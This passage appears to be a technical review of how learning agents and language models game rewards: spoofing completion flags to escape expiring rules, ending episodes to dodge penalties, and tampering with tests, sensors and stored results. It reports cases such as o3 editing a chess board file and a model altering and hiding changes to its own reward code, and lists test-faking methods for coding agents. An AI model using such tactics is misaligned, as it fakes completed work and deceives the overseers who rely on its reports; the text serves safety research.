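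The advantage of spoofing shrinks as the delivery proceeds. A robot that drives honestly for t steps and then spoofs earns 2t + 3(20 − t) − 4 = 56 − t, which is more than 50 only if t is less than 6. Spoofing therefore earns more only when more than four constrained steps remain, so a robot four steps from the door gains nothing from a false report.

The incentive to spoof grows with the length of the job. If honest delivery took 15 steps, it would earn 45 points, while spoofing at once would still earn 56. If delivery took 3 steps, it would earn 57, so the robot would do better to deliver the parcel. To make immediate spoofing earn less than honest delivery on the 10-step job, the operator would have to raise the expected penalty above 10 points, for example by setting a fine of 20 and checking more than half of all confirmations.

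Rewarding the robot for the flag itself would give it a different motive. Suppose the speed limit is permanent and the flag gives the robot 5 points. Honest delivery then scores 45, a false confirmation 41, and never finishing 40, so the robot gains from a false report only when it cannot deliver, for example because a gate is locked. If the limit expires and the flag also gives 5 points, honest delivery scores 55 and immediate spoofing 61. The reward adds 5 points to both, so the 6-point difference still comes entirely from escaping the speed limit.

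### Hurrying, spoofing and waiting

An expiring rule also affects agents that never falsify anything. The robot gains 1 point for each step earlier that it makes a real delivery. The operator often wants this, because it leads the robot to choose a shorter route. But the robot will also accept up to 1 point in other penalties for each step it saves, and it will ignore any harm that the specification leaves out, such as alarming people by squeezing past them. The expiring limit therefore adds time pressure during the period when the operator wanted the robot to be careful.

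*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes agents that bring about the condition that lifts a rule, but for the wrong reason, and calls this norm avoidance. In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, which earns it more, and then speeds to make up the time. In another, a version of Pac-Man may eat a ghost only when the ghost is orange and next to it, to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Neither agent creates a false record, because the tram really is late and the orange ghost really is close.

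The thesis compares this with reports that people adopted dogs during Covid-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners could go outside. Someone who wanted a dog anyway would also have adopted one, so the adoption alone does not show whether a person was trying to avoid the rule.

An agent can also wait until the rule expires to do what it forbids, without trying to end the rule early. Suppose the robot can earn 5 extra points, once and at any step, by racing through a schoolyard. The limit forbids this before delivery, so the robot delivers honestly and races through the schoolyard afterwards. If points earned later count as much as points earned now, the robot loses nothing by waiting. The extra points raise the gain from expiry, as defined above, by 5, but give the robot no extra reason to deliver sooner.

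Each effect needs a different remedy. A confirmation that the robot cannot forge prevents spoofing but does not protect the schoolyard. For that, the operator has to keep the rule in force for as long as the danger lasts.

### Events that an agent can rig

An agent can end a rule early only if its behaviour affects when the rule ends. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, formalise this idea by representing an event as a function that takes a complete history, meaning all the agent's observations and actions, and returns the probability that the event happened in that history. The event is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, its expected probability is the same for every policy the agent could follow from then on. Otherwise it is riggable.

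An expiry condition is riggable if the agent's actions can affect when it is met. An agent can't change when a fixed 15-day quarantine ends, but a delivery robot can keep a completion flag from being set by standing still, even if nobody can forge the flag. Riggability is therefore not a defect in itself.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example is a robot at a concert venue. It first works at the entrance, where it gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. The model follows one guest:

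1. The guest is equally likely to be an adult or under age, and looks the right age two times in three.
2. The robot gives a wristband, withholds one, or checks the guest's ID, which always gives the right answer but costs the robot 1 point.
3. If the robot did not check, a human does so 1 percent of the time. The human corrects any mistake, and the robot loses 1 point for it.
4. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving a drink to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

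A robot that cared only about the entrance would never check ID and would give wristbands to guests who look like adults. It would be wrong about a third of them, and a human would catch 1 percent of those mistakes, so the robot would lose an average of 1/300 of a point per guest. If it then works at the bar, half its guests have wristbands and buy drinks, and its total is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50.

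The robot does better by giving everyone a wristband. Half the guests are under age and a human checks 1 percent of them, so the robot loses a point and sells no drink in 1 case in 200, and gains a point in the other 199. Its average score per guest is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100, almost twice as much. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this is the best policy.

The condition pG > k gives the same result. A wristband is worth 1 point to the robot, because a guest brings in a point at the bar only with a wristband, so G is 1. For a guest who looks under age, giving a wristband instead of withholding it raises the chance that the guest reaches the bar with a wristband from 1/300 to 298/300, so p is 0.99. It also raises the expected penalty from 1/300 to 2/300, so k is about 0.003. If the penalty stayed at 1 point, humans would have to check three guests in four before the robot had nothing to gain.

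The robot earns no points for issuing the wristband, but issues it because that lifts a restriction on profitable sales. This is unusually close to spoofing a flag to escape a rule. However, the example is a calculation about an ideal agent, not an experiment, and the restriction is a 1-point loss rather than an outright ban.

An agent can sometimes manipulate its reward even when the event that determines it is unriggable. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Normally the agent earns a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The event is unriggable because the chance that a white win is the rewarded outcome is one half either way. The agent still reverses the reward,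 because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Something similar can happen with a rule that lapses. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the delivery robot has a busy or a quiet day, and its speed limit lifts only on quiet days, when speed earns it nothing. If the robot can change the rule before the toss so that the limit lifts on busy days instead, the limit still lifts half the time, but now when speed is valuable. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process for choosing the reward is uninfluenceable if the choice depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent may discover but cannot alter.

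### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Designers often do not know the numbers needed to calculate G, p and k, but they may know what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which show a decision, the quantities that matter to the agent (utilities) and other variables. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, so the method also covers agents that act over many steps.

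An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its influence on that variable matters to its utility. The test is to give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision, while the original decision keeps all its other effects. The incentive exists if this changes expected utility under every optimal policy. The change can be in either direction, so the definition also covers an agent with a reason to keep a flag down.

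Everitt and colleagues prove a simple graphical test. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility. For the delivery robot, there is such a chain:

policy → completion flag → speed limit → points for distance

If setting the flag also triggers a fee, it creates a second chain, policy → completion flag → fee. The test then gives the same result for the flag whether the designer is worried about credit, escape from the limit, or both. To separate these motives, the designer has to examine each chain, since removing the fee still leaves the chain from the flag to the end of the limit.

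The robot can set the flag honestly by delivering the parcel, so an incentive to control the flag is not necessarily an incentive to falsify it. A more detailed diagram could show both routes by including the parcel's delivery. Honest work would follow the path policy → parcel delivered → flag, while spoofing would follow a direct arrow from policy to flag. If the robot can set the flag only by delivering the parcel, the direct arrow disappears and only the honest path remains.

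The test shows only that an incentive is possible, because a diagram contains arrows but no quantities. If the robot earned 2 points a step at any speed, the arrows would be the same but the flag would not affect its earnings. Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers that fits its arrows would produce one, while a particular model "has" the incentive only if its own numbers produce it. They also note that the method cannot compare the strengths of incentives, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether a 4-point expected penalty is enough.

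The negative result is more definite. If no chain runs from the decision through the flag to a utility, no choice of numbers can create an incentive to control the flag. This guarantee holds only if the designer has drawn every arrow. If the designer forgot that the robot can write to the delivery database, the diagram may make an unsafe robot look safe.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) move from possible incentives to the reasons for an actual decision. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its chosen action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he still would if Alice's car were sure to burn anyway. He therefore intends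 to get the money but not to destroy the car. For an agent to intend an outcome, the outcome must lie between the decision and a utility in the graph, as with a control incentive.

An observer can apply the idea by holding an outcome fixed and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Similarly, removing one of the delivery robot's two motives shows whether the other is enough on its own.

The motives may also work only in combination. Suppose the robot is three constrained steps from the door, loses 4 points for a false confirmation, and earns a bonus of 2 for an early one. Freedom is worth 3 points, so freedom and the bonus together outweigh the penalty, but neither does alone. Removing either one stops the spoofing, so an experimenter who tried only one change would wrongly conclude that the robot had a single motive. Ward and colleagues allow for such cases by looking for the smallest set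 of outcomes that together explain the decision.

With language models, it is hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. In one of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. Telling an agent that its safety rule no longer applies could have a similar side effect, because it draws attention to the rule.

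### When there is no incentive

Because an act pays only if pG > k, an agent has no incentive to end a rule early in three kinds of case.

G is zero when the agent has nothing to gain after the rule expires, as with a robot that never needs to go fast. An indifferent agent may still misbehave, like the maze robot, but a small penalty for spoofing gives it a reason not to spoof.

If the agent cannot influence the flag, as with a rule that ends on a fixed date, p is zero. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticize an earlier definition of incentives for ignoring whether the agent has any influence. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if the program could do nothing to make that happen. For a flag that a person sets, p is zero only if the agent cannot persuade, mislead or pressure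 that person. Even when p is zero, the agent can wait for the rule to end and then do what it prohibited.

Finally, a penalty may cancel the gain. If the delivery robot loses 1 point for every step that remains when its flag goes up, it earns 50 − 10 = 40 by delivering honestly and 56 − 20 = 36 by spoofing immediately. But it also earns 40 by never finishing, so the operator now needs some other reward for real deliveries. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective rewards similarly add or subtract reward at the moment of change.

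The agents in the thesis on norm avoidance treat avoiding violations as their first priority. Their second is avoiding conduct that a rule would have forbidden if the agent had not brought about the exception itself. Reward ranks below both, so no amount of it can outweigh them. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely.

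The thesis compares this approach with pure reward maximization in six small examples. The reward-maximizing policy behaved as intended in only one, where a car drove on the pavement because the road was blocked and there was no other route. Three versions of the priority scheme behaved as intended in four, five and six of the examples. The most successful version also lets an agent use an exception that arose while it was legitimately pursuing another goal, but the designer has to label the goals in advance. All six examples are simple worlds in which every action has only one possible result.

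### Whether trained agents follow the incentive

All these calculations describe the best possible policy, which training rarely produces. An agent might never discover that it can set its own flag, or might discover this and still not set it. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

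Some evidence supports this objection. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models used their full abilities on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, but the models could repeat them as often as they liked. The researchers estimated how well each model could have done on the whole task from its accuracy at measuring alone. Most models did worse than this estimate, often because they took too few measurements. But the tests date from spring 2025, and current models are far more capable agents.

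An agent that responds poorly to incentives is not necessarily safer. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents. In one study, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. A penalty is part of k in the inequality, but it deters only an agent that responds to it. An agent like Anchor might spoof a flag even when spoofing has no net benefit.

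*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models for a similar calculation, described by the economist Gary Becker, in which people break a rule when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty. The models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten models complied every time. The researchers then added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, which made breaking the rule profitable on average. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time.

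Becker's theory explains only part of this result. A model that only compared costs would have broken the rule even more readily when there was no fine. The stated fine seems to have led some models to treat the prohibited act as something they could pay for. If so, an operator who tells an agent the penalty for a false confirmation could make spoofing more likely.

Training can also make a policy follow incentives it never calculates, because training strengthens whatever behavior has earned reward. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple learning programs in a small grid world. The programs were supposed to find out from a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. In one version, the mother always answered "banker" and the father "doctor". The programs learned to visit the mother first, which fixed banker, the easier goal, as their goal, and then to collect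 the money. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the programs learned not to ask. In both cases they controlled a riggable event to choose what they would earn points for, although they were not escaping a safety rule.

Larger models show related behaviour. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models against scoring models that did not check facts. When the scoring model gave higher scores to confident detail, the trained models invented details about things that do not exist in 97 to 100 percent of tests. The researchers also found an early sign that models learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers an audit. That would be a response to the expected penalty for detection, which k measures, although it would earn these models a better score rather than free them from a rule.

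Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model can behave in highly rewarded ways without having any internal idea of reward. To test whether beliefs about reward affected a model's choices, they trained copies of it on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, and others learned that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capability, with no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent after learning that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87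 and 9 percent.

The o3 models broke their promise in order to get credit, and no rule expired when they finished. Even so, the growing gap between the two figures weakens the objection that trained policies do not optimize. Further training may teach an agent to notice and pursue the gain from a rule's expiry, so a designer can't rely on its failure to do so.

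## Ending the episode to escape further costs

Ending an episode spares an agent any further costs, though it gives the agent no new freedom. If a safety rule imposes a cost at every step, those costs stop when the episode ends, and either a delivery or a crash can end it.

### The value after the last step

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function V(s), which estimates the reward still to come from state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, gives the usual form:

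- y = r + γV(s′) if the episode continues
- y = r if the episode ends

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second line has no V(s′) because the algorithm counts everything after termination as zero. Kobayashi points out that zero is a neutral guess only if rewards average zero. If they are mostly negative, zero is better than anything the agent can get by continuing.

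Take an episode that lasts ten steps unless the agent leaves after the second, and ignore discounting:

| Reward per step | Leave after step 2 | Stay for all 10 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −10 | Leave |
| +1 | 2 | 10 | Stay |

The two rows differ by a constant 2 points per step. If every episode had to last ten steps, that constant would add 20 to every policy's total and leave their ranking unchanged. But the agent can choose how long the episode lasts, so the constant changes which policy scores highest.

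In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still get some reward, it avoids any action that is certain to end its run. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They also proved that, for this agent, ending the run is equivalent to entering an absorbing state where the reward is always zero.

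### Imitation learners that quit or linger

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two test environments, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, that are much like the ten-step example. Each has three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states, or step from the second into the third, which ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−.

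Most of the algorithms tested had to learn from an expert's demonstrations, without seeing these rewards. Of three implementations of one algorithm, GAIL, two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. A perfect score in one environment therefore showed only that the implementation's bias happened to suit the task.

Another algorithm learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, all of equal length. Its performance varied between runs, from random to expert level. In these environments, all clips of the same length have the same value, so the comparisons gave it no information about when to stop.

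Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had already identified the cause of GAIL's biases. GAIL trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and rewards the learner for actions that look like the expert's. Programmers commonly use one of two formulas for the reward:

- −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode (survival bias).
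- log D is never positive, so the learner gains by cutting the episode short (termination bias).

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with an example that has two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner could instead return from the second state to the first before repeating the expert's route. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the learner collects the reward for the first step twice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and their discriminator values, the longer route earns about 37 percent more than the expert's.

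They also tested the effect of the reward's sign alone. They fixed D at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward, and used no expert data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score.

These learners prolonged or shortened their episodes because of the sign of their rewards, not to claim credit for unfinished work or escape a safety rule. A safety penalty can also make rewards negative, which gives a learner the same reason to end an episode early.

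### Safety charges that stop with the episode

Suppose the delivery robot's route takes ten steps along a crowded pavement. The operator deducts 1 point per step for the risk to pedestrians and awards 5 points for the delivery. Completing the route scores 5 − 10 = −5. If the robot instead drives into a ditch on its first step and this ends the episode, it scores −1.

An operator worried about safety might respond by doubling the penalty. The robot then scores −15 on the route and −2 in the ditch, so the ditch's advantage grows from 4 points to 13. The reward for delivery, by contrast, gives the robot a reason to stay on the road.

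The problem arises because the robot cannot avoid the penalty while it works. If it were penalized only for steps above walking pace, it could drive carefully without penalty and earn the full 5 points for a delivery. But many designs also include a small penalty for every step, to discourage dawdling, and this creates the same problem.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example. An agent loses 1 point per move and can reach its goal in two moves or an unsafe state in one. Reaching either ends the episode. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other move, the best policy always goes there. Going to the goal becomes better only when that penalty exceeds 2 points.

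Kobayashi showed the effect in controllers trained to balance a simulated double pendulum. The learning algorithms set the value after the end of an episode to zero. He shifted the rewards to be always positive in one version and always negative in the other. One algorithm scored 5,501 on average with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. A second algorithm's score fell from 8,662 to 36.

### When breaking the rule is the way out

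Some safety methods end the episode as soon as the agent breaks a constraint. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) uses this as its strict setting. The agent then loses all the reward it could have earned later, which deters it only if that reward is positive. If the agent would have lost points in the remaining steps, it can avoid that loss by breaking the constraint.

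*HASARD* (2025) is a set of test environments for agents that learn from images. Its strict version ends the episode, withholds all rewards and imposes substantial costs, so the agent cannot benefit just by stopping.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies episodes that an outside observer can end, as when a passenger stops a self-driving car. The observer becomes more likely to intervene as bad conduct accumulates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 while the car drives and are zero after the intervention, so the car never gains by being stopped. If rewards were between −1 and 0, the same learning method would give the car a reason to drive badly so that the passenger stops it, because that would end the negative rewards.

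*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", makes termination gradual. At each step, the algorithm computes a termination probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. It then multiplies the rewards for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, while the simulated robot keeps moving.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found that this method works badly with penalties. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. Designers usually deduct points from such robots for using too much power. Suppose a step earns 2 points for the task and loses 3 for power, a net reward of −1. If the robot also breaks a torque limit and δ is 0.25, the net reward rises to −0.75. If δ is 1, it rises to zero, and all later rewards are zero too.

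Power use rises with torque, so the robot tends to break the limit in the same steps where the power penalty is large. If the step had earned 5 points for the task, the violation would have cut the net gain from 2 points to 1.5, so breaking the limit would not by itself have increased the robot's reward. Even then, each unit of power would have reduced the reward by less during the violation.

The researchers fixed this by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high use. The reward is largest at zero power and falls towards zero as power rises. Because every term is non-negative, a higher δ can only reduce the total. In simulation, the robot broke none of its hard limits, for which δ is 1. It spent up to ten times less time breaking its soft limits than a robot trained without constraints. That comparison measures the effect of the constraints as a whole, not the effect of changing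 penalties into rewards.

*SoloParkour* (2024), which trains robots to move over obstacles, uses a cruder method to keep rewards from going negative. It adds 0.5 points to the reward at each step and sets the result to zero if it is still negative, so a slightly bad step and a very bad one can both earn zero.

Even with non-negative rewards, a robot can gain by violating a soft limit. If it expects 100 more points and a small violation gives a termination probability of δ = 0.01, the violation lowers its expected total by about 1 point, so the robot benefits if the violation earns it more than that. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accordingly describe soft constraints as strong preferences, not guarantees.

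The threat of termination can also be too weak in one part of a task, because the algorithm measures each violation against the largest so far. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling object, grip it and stop its spin. Large violations in one phase set the scale for every phase, so a constraint could have almost no effect where precision mattered most.

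Each such constraint has a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5 percent of 1,000 randomized trials. It could avoid the tight limits by never touching the object, but it could earn the reward for stopping the spin only through a good grip.

### The Road Runner agent

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player scores by eating birdseed and knocking out a pursuing coyote. In a familiar story, a learning agent supposedly lost a life at the end of level 1 to avoid level 2, which sounds like another case of escape.

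*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a different case, citing earlier work. By dying at a precise moment, the agent can repeat part of level 1. It earns more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

The death therefore doesn't end the game. If it did, the agent would lose the points it was trying to collect. The agent dies to earn more points, not to escape a cost, and the CoastRunners boat kept circling to hit the same targets for the same reason.

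### Repairs and their limits

One fix is to assign a nonzero value to the state after the episode ends. In the ten-step example, an agent that leaves after step 2 could lose 1 point for each of the eight steps it skipped. It would then score −10 whether it left or stayed.

Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn this value. It receives the absorbing state at the end of both the expert's and the learner's runs, so it can estimate whether the expert would have ended up there. They tested the repair on simulated tasks that a robot arm had to finish quickly. With the always-positive reward and no repair, the learner failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while the repaired version learned quickly.

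A designer can set the value of unsafe states by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes every unsafe state absorbing and gives the agent a reward of −C at each step there. The penalty must be large enough that even the worst safe future is better than the best unsafe one. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and an agent that can no longer avoid an unsafe state can go at most ten steps before reaching it. The worst safe future gives a reward of −1 at every step. The best unsafe one gives 0 for ten steps and −C at every step after that, so C must exceed 1/0.99¹⁰, or about 1.11.

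Giving every ending the same value fails when some endings are good and others bad. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) ran tests in grid worlds where an episode could end at the goal, in lava or at the wrong door. Kostrikov and colleagues' method learned inferior policies there because every ending led to the same absorbing state.

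Jena and colleagues instead used the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and reported better results. Their argument for it assumes a discriminator that always recognizes the expert's actions. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that learners given this reward often end the episode early, because the discriminator easily spots their clumsy actions at the start of training and makes most rewards negative.

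The Gymnasium library separates time limits from true endings, so a learning algorithm can add the estimated cost of continuing when time runs out. A robot then can't avoid that cost by stalling. Adding such an estimate after a crash is less reliable. The agent may have met the state after a timeout in other runs, but nothing ever follows a crash, so there is no data to base the estimate on. When Kobayashi treated crashes this way on the pendulum with negative rewards, one algorithm scored 61 and the other 6,443.

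His own method deliberately underestimates the value after every ending. With it, the two scores rose to 6,020 and 8,132. But the method undervalues successful endings, so the agent may keep searching after it has found a good one. In a simulated reaching task with negative rewards, the first algorithm scored lower with the method (−11.4) than without it (−8.6).

A designer can also charge the remaining cost in one payment at the exit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate how large the payment for an unsafe ending must be. The reward there must be lower than the smaller of R_min and

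(R_min − R_max) × D / C

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. In this formula, D is the longest expected time to any ending, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In their two-move example, the lowest reward is −1, the highest is 0, D is 2 and C is 1, which gives the threshold of −2.

A designer rarely knows D and C, so the researchers' algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has seen. In an unpredictable environment, it raises the penalty gradually as the agent enters unsafe states. Starting with a very large penalty would avoid that delay but slow learning.

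Even a large enough penalty may not reliably prevent a forbidden outcome. Saunders and colleagues penalized agents in Pong and Road Runner more for a forbidden outcome than the agents could earn in a whole episode, yet the agents never stopped causing it. In Pong, this happened because agents that had learned to avoid the outcome forgot how during later training and had to learn again.

A penalty for ending an episode early must distinguish finishing the task from quitting. If a delivery robot is penalized for unused steps after every early ending, it receives the same penalty for a quick delivery as for quickly driving into a ditch. The penalty therefore has to depend on whether the parcel arrived. If the learning algorithm uses a completion flag to determine this, a robot that can set the flag can quit without delivering the parcel and avoid the penalty.

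## Tampering with the completion signal

A completion flag depends on several steps. Someone does the work, a sensor or test measures the result, a program determines whether it counts as done, and a database stores the answer. Other programs then read that answer, for example to pay a fee or lift a speed limit. An agent that wants the flag set without doing the work can interfere at any of these steps.

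### From the doorstep to the database

Suppose a scanner at the door reads the label on the delivery robot's parcel. An acceptance program compares the label and the address with the order, and sets the flag if they match. A coding agent's work passes through a similar chain:

| Link | What the robot could do | What a coding agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| **World** | Leave the parcel at the wrong flat in the right building | Write code that works only for the tested inputs |
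| **Sensor or test** | Show the scanner a copy of the label | Edit or delete a test |
| **Evaluating program** | Change the acceptance rule so that every scan matches | Make the test software report failures as passes |
| **Stored flag** | Write "delivered" into the database | Write "passed" into the results file |

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish function tampering, which changes the program that computes the reward, from input tampering, which falsifies the program's input. Leaving the parcel at the wrong flat is gaming but not tampering, while showing the scanner a copied label is input tampering.

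How to classify tampering with the other two links depends on where the reward function begins. If one program handles both acceptance and payment, changing the acceptance rule is function tampering. If a separate payment program only reads the flag, changing the acceptance rule or forging a database entry gives that program a false input.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function. A plan to install a function that gives higher rewards then gets no extra reward, because the current function still scores the plan. But if the current function rewards a completion flag, a forged flag scores as well as a real one.

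The speed limiter has the same weakness: an operator who protects its code but not the flag has left the easier route open.

Stored data is a realistic target for tampering. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against an engine it could not beat. The model produced a win by editing the file that stored the board position, even though that file held no completion flag. It hacked its environment in 88 percent of runs and never won fairly.

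### Two older cases

An early example of a falsified input is a 2017 grasping task in which a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe how the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be holding the object. The hand did not alter the camera, so the case is near the border between gaming and input tampering.

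Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which gaming led to reward tampering. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first task rewarded flattering a user's political views, and a later one let the model alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. Finally, the researchers put the model in a situation they had never trained it on, giving it access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward.

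The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. The setting made tampering easier than usual, because the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private space to plan in. Altering the checklist is a clear case of spoofing, but the model did it for reward, and making the list look complete did not lift any restriction.

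### Tests as completion flags

For a coding agent, the completion signal is usually a passing set of tests. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) describes a common setup in which an agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check its fix. Developers also use these tests to train models by reinforcement learning, so a fake pass that nobody notices earns reward.

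Besides changing the tests, an agent can end the test run early with a status code that means success. It can also return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or add a configuration file that turns failures into passes in the final report. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied these three methods in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. All three work because ordinary test software runs the agent's code and loads its files, which lets them interfere with the test.

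Hu and colleagues identified fakes by running each program through the ordinary test software and a stricter evaluator, which called the program in a separate process and compared the answers as plain text. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three methods, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. This avoids blaming an agent for suspicious code that had no effect, but it misses any trick outside the three, such as storing the expected answers in the program.

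*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in real coding tasks, so software can recognise an agent that uses one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods, which were hidden extra tests, a check for edited test files and a language model acting as judge. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

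Gaming is even easier to detect when an agent cannot complete the task honestly. In two of its settings, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* changes one test in each programming problem to expect a wrong answer, so an agent can pass every test only by gaming. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar project at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, in which some leading models cheated on most of the impossible tasks. More capable models generally cheated more.

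Some behaviour that researchers call cheating leaves the completion flag accurate. Gui gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects, and removed every copy of the official repair from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for it, in the project's history, in deleted data or elsewhere on the disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded search came in a task where inspecting installed software was ordinary work. If a model had found and used the official repair, the fault would have been fixed. That would spoil a measurement of the model's ability, but it would not be spoofing.

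### What raises the rate, and what the rates count

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, on eight kinds of task. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average rise was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others.

Part of this may reflect competence, because some models could not get far enough to cheat on one task before the extra training. In that task, an agent had to answer several questions from files, one of which was empty, and the scoring program checked only that each answer existed and had the right format. When the researchers told models to skip any question they could not answer, the rate of invented answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, which still invented them 7 percent of the time. Similar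 permission worked less well on the programming problems with a wrong test.

Asking models not to cheat has a similarly uneven effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises in which a secret string proves success. Some models looked the string up online or read it from the testing system. Strict instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, but increased it in four models.

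*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes a small test of input tampering. In Tomato Watering, an agent should keep tomatoes watered, but one square of the grid makes every tomato look watered while the agent stands on it. The observed reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and the hidden reward counts those that are:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
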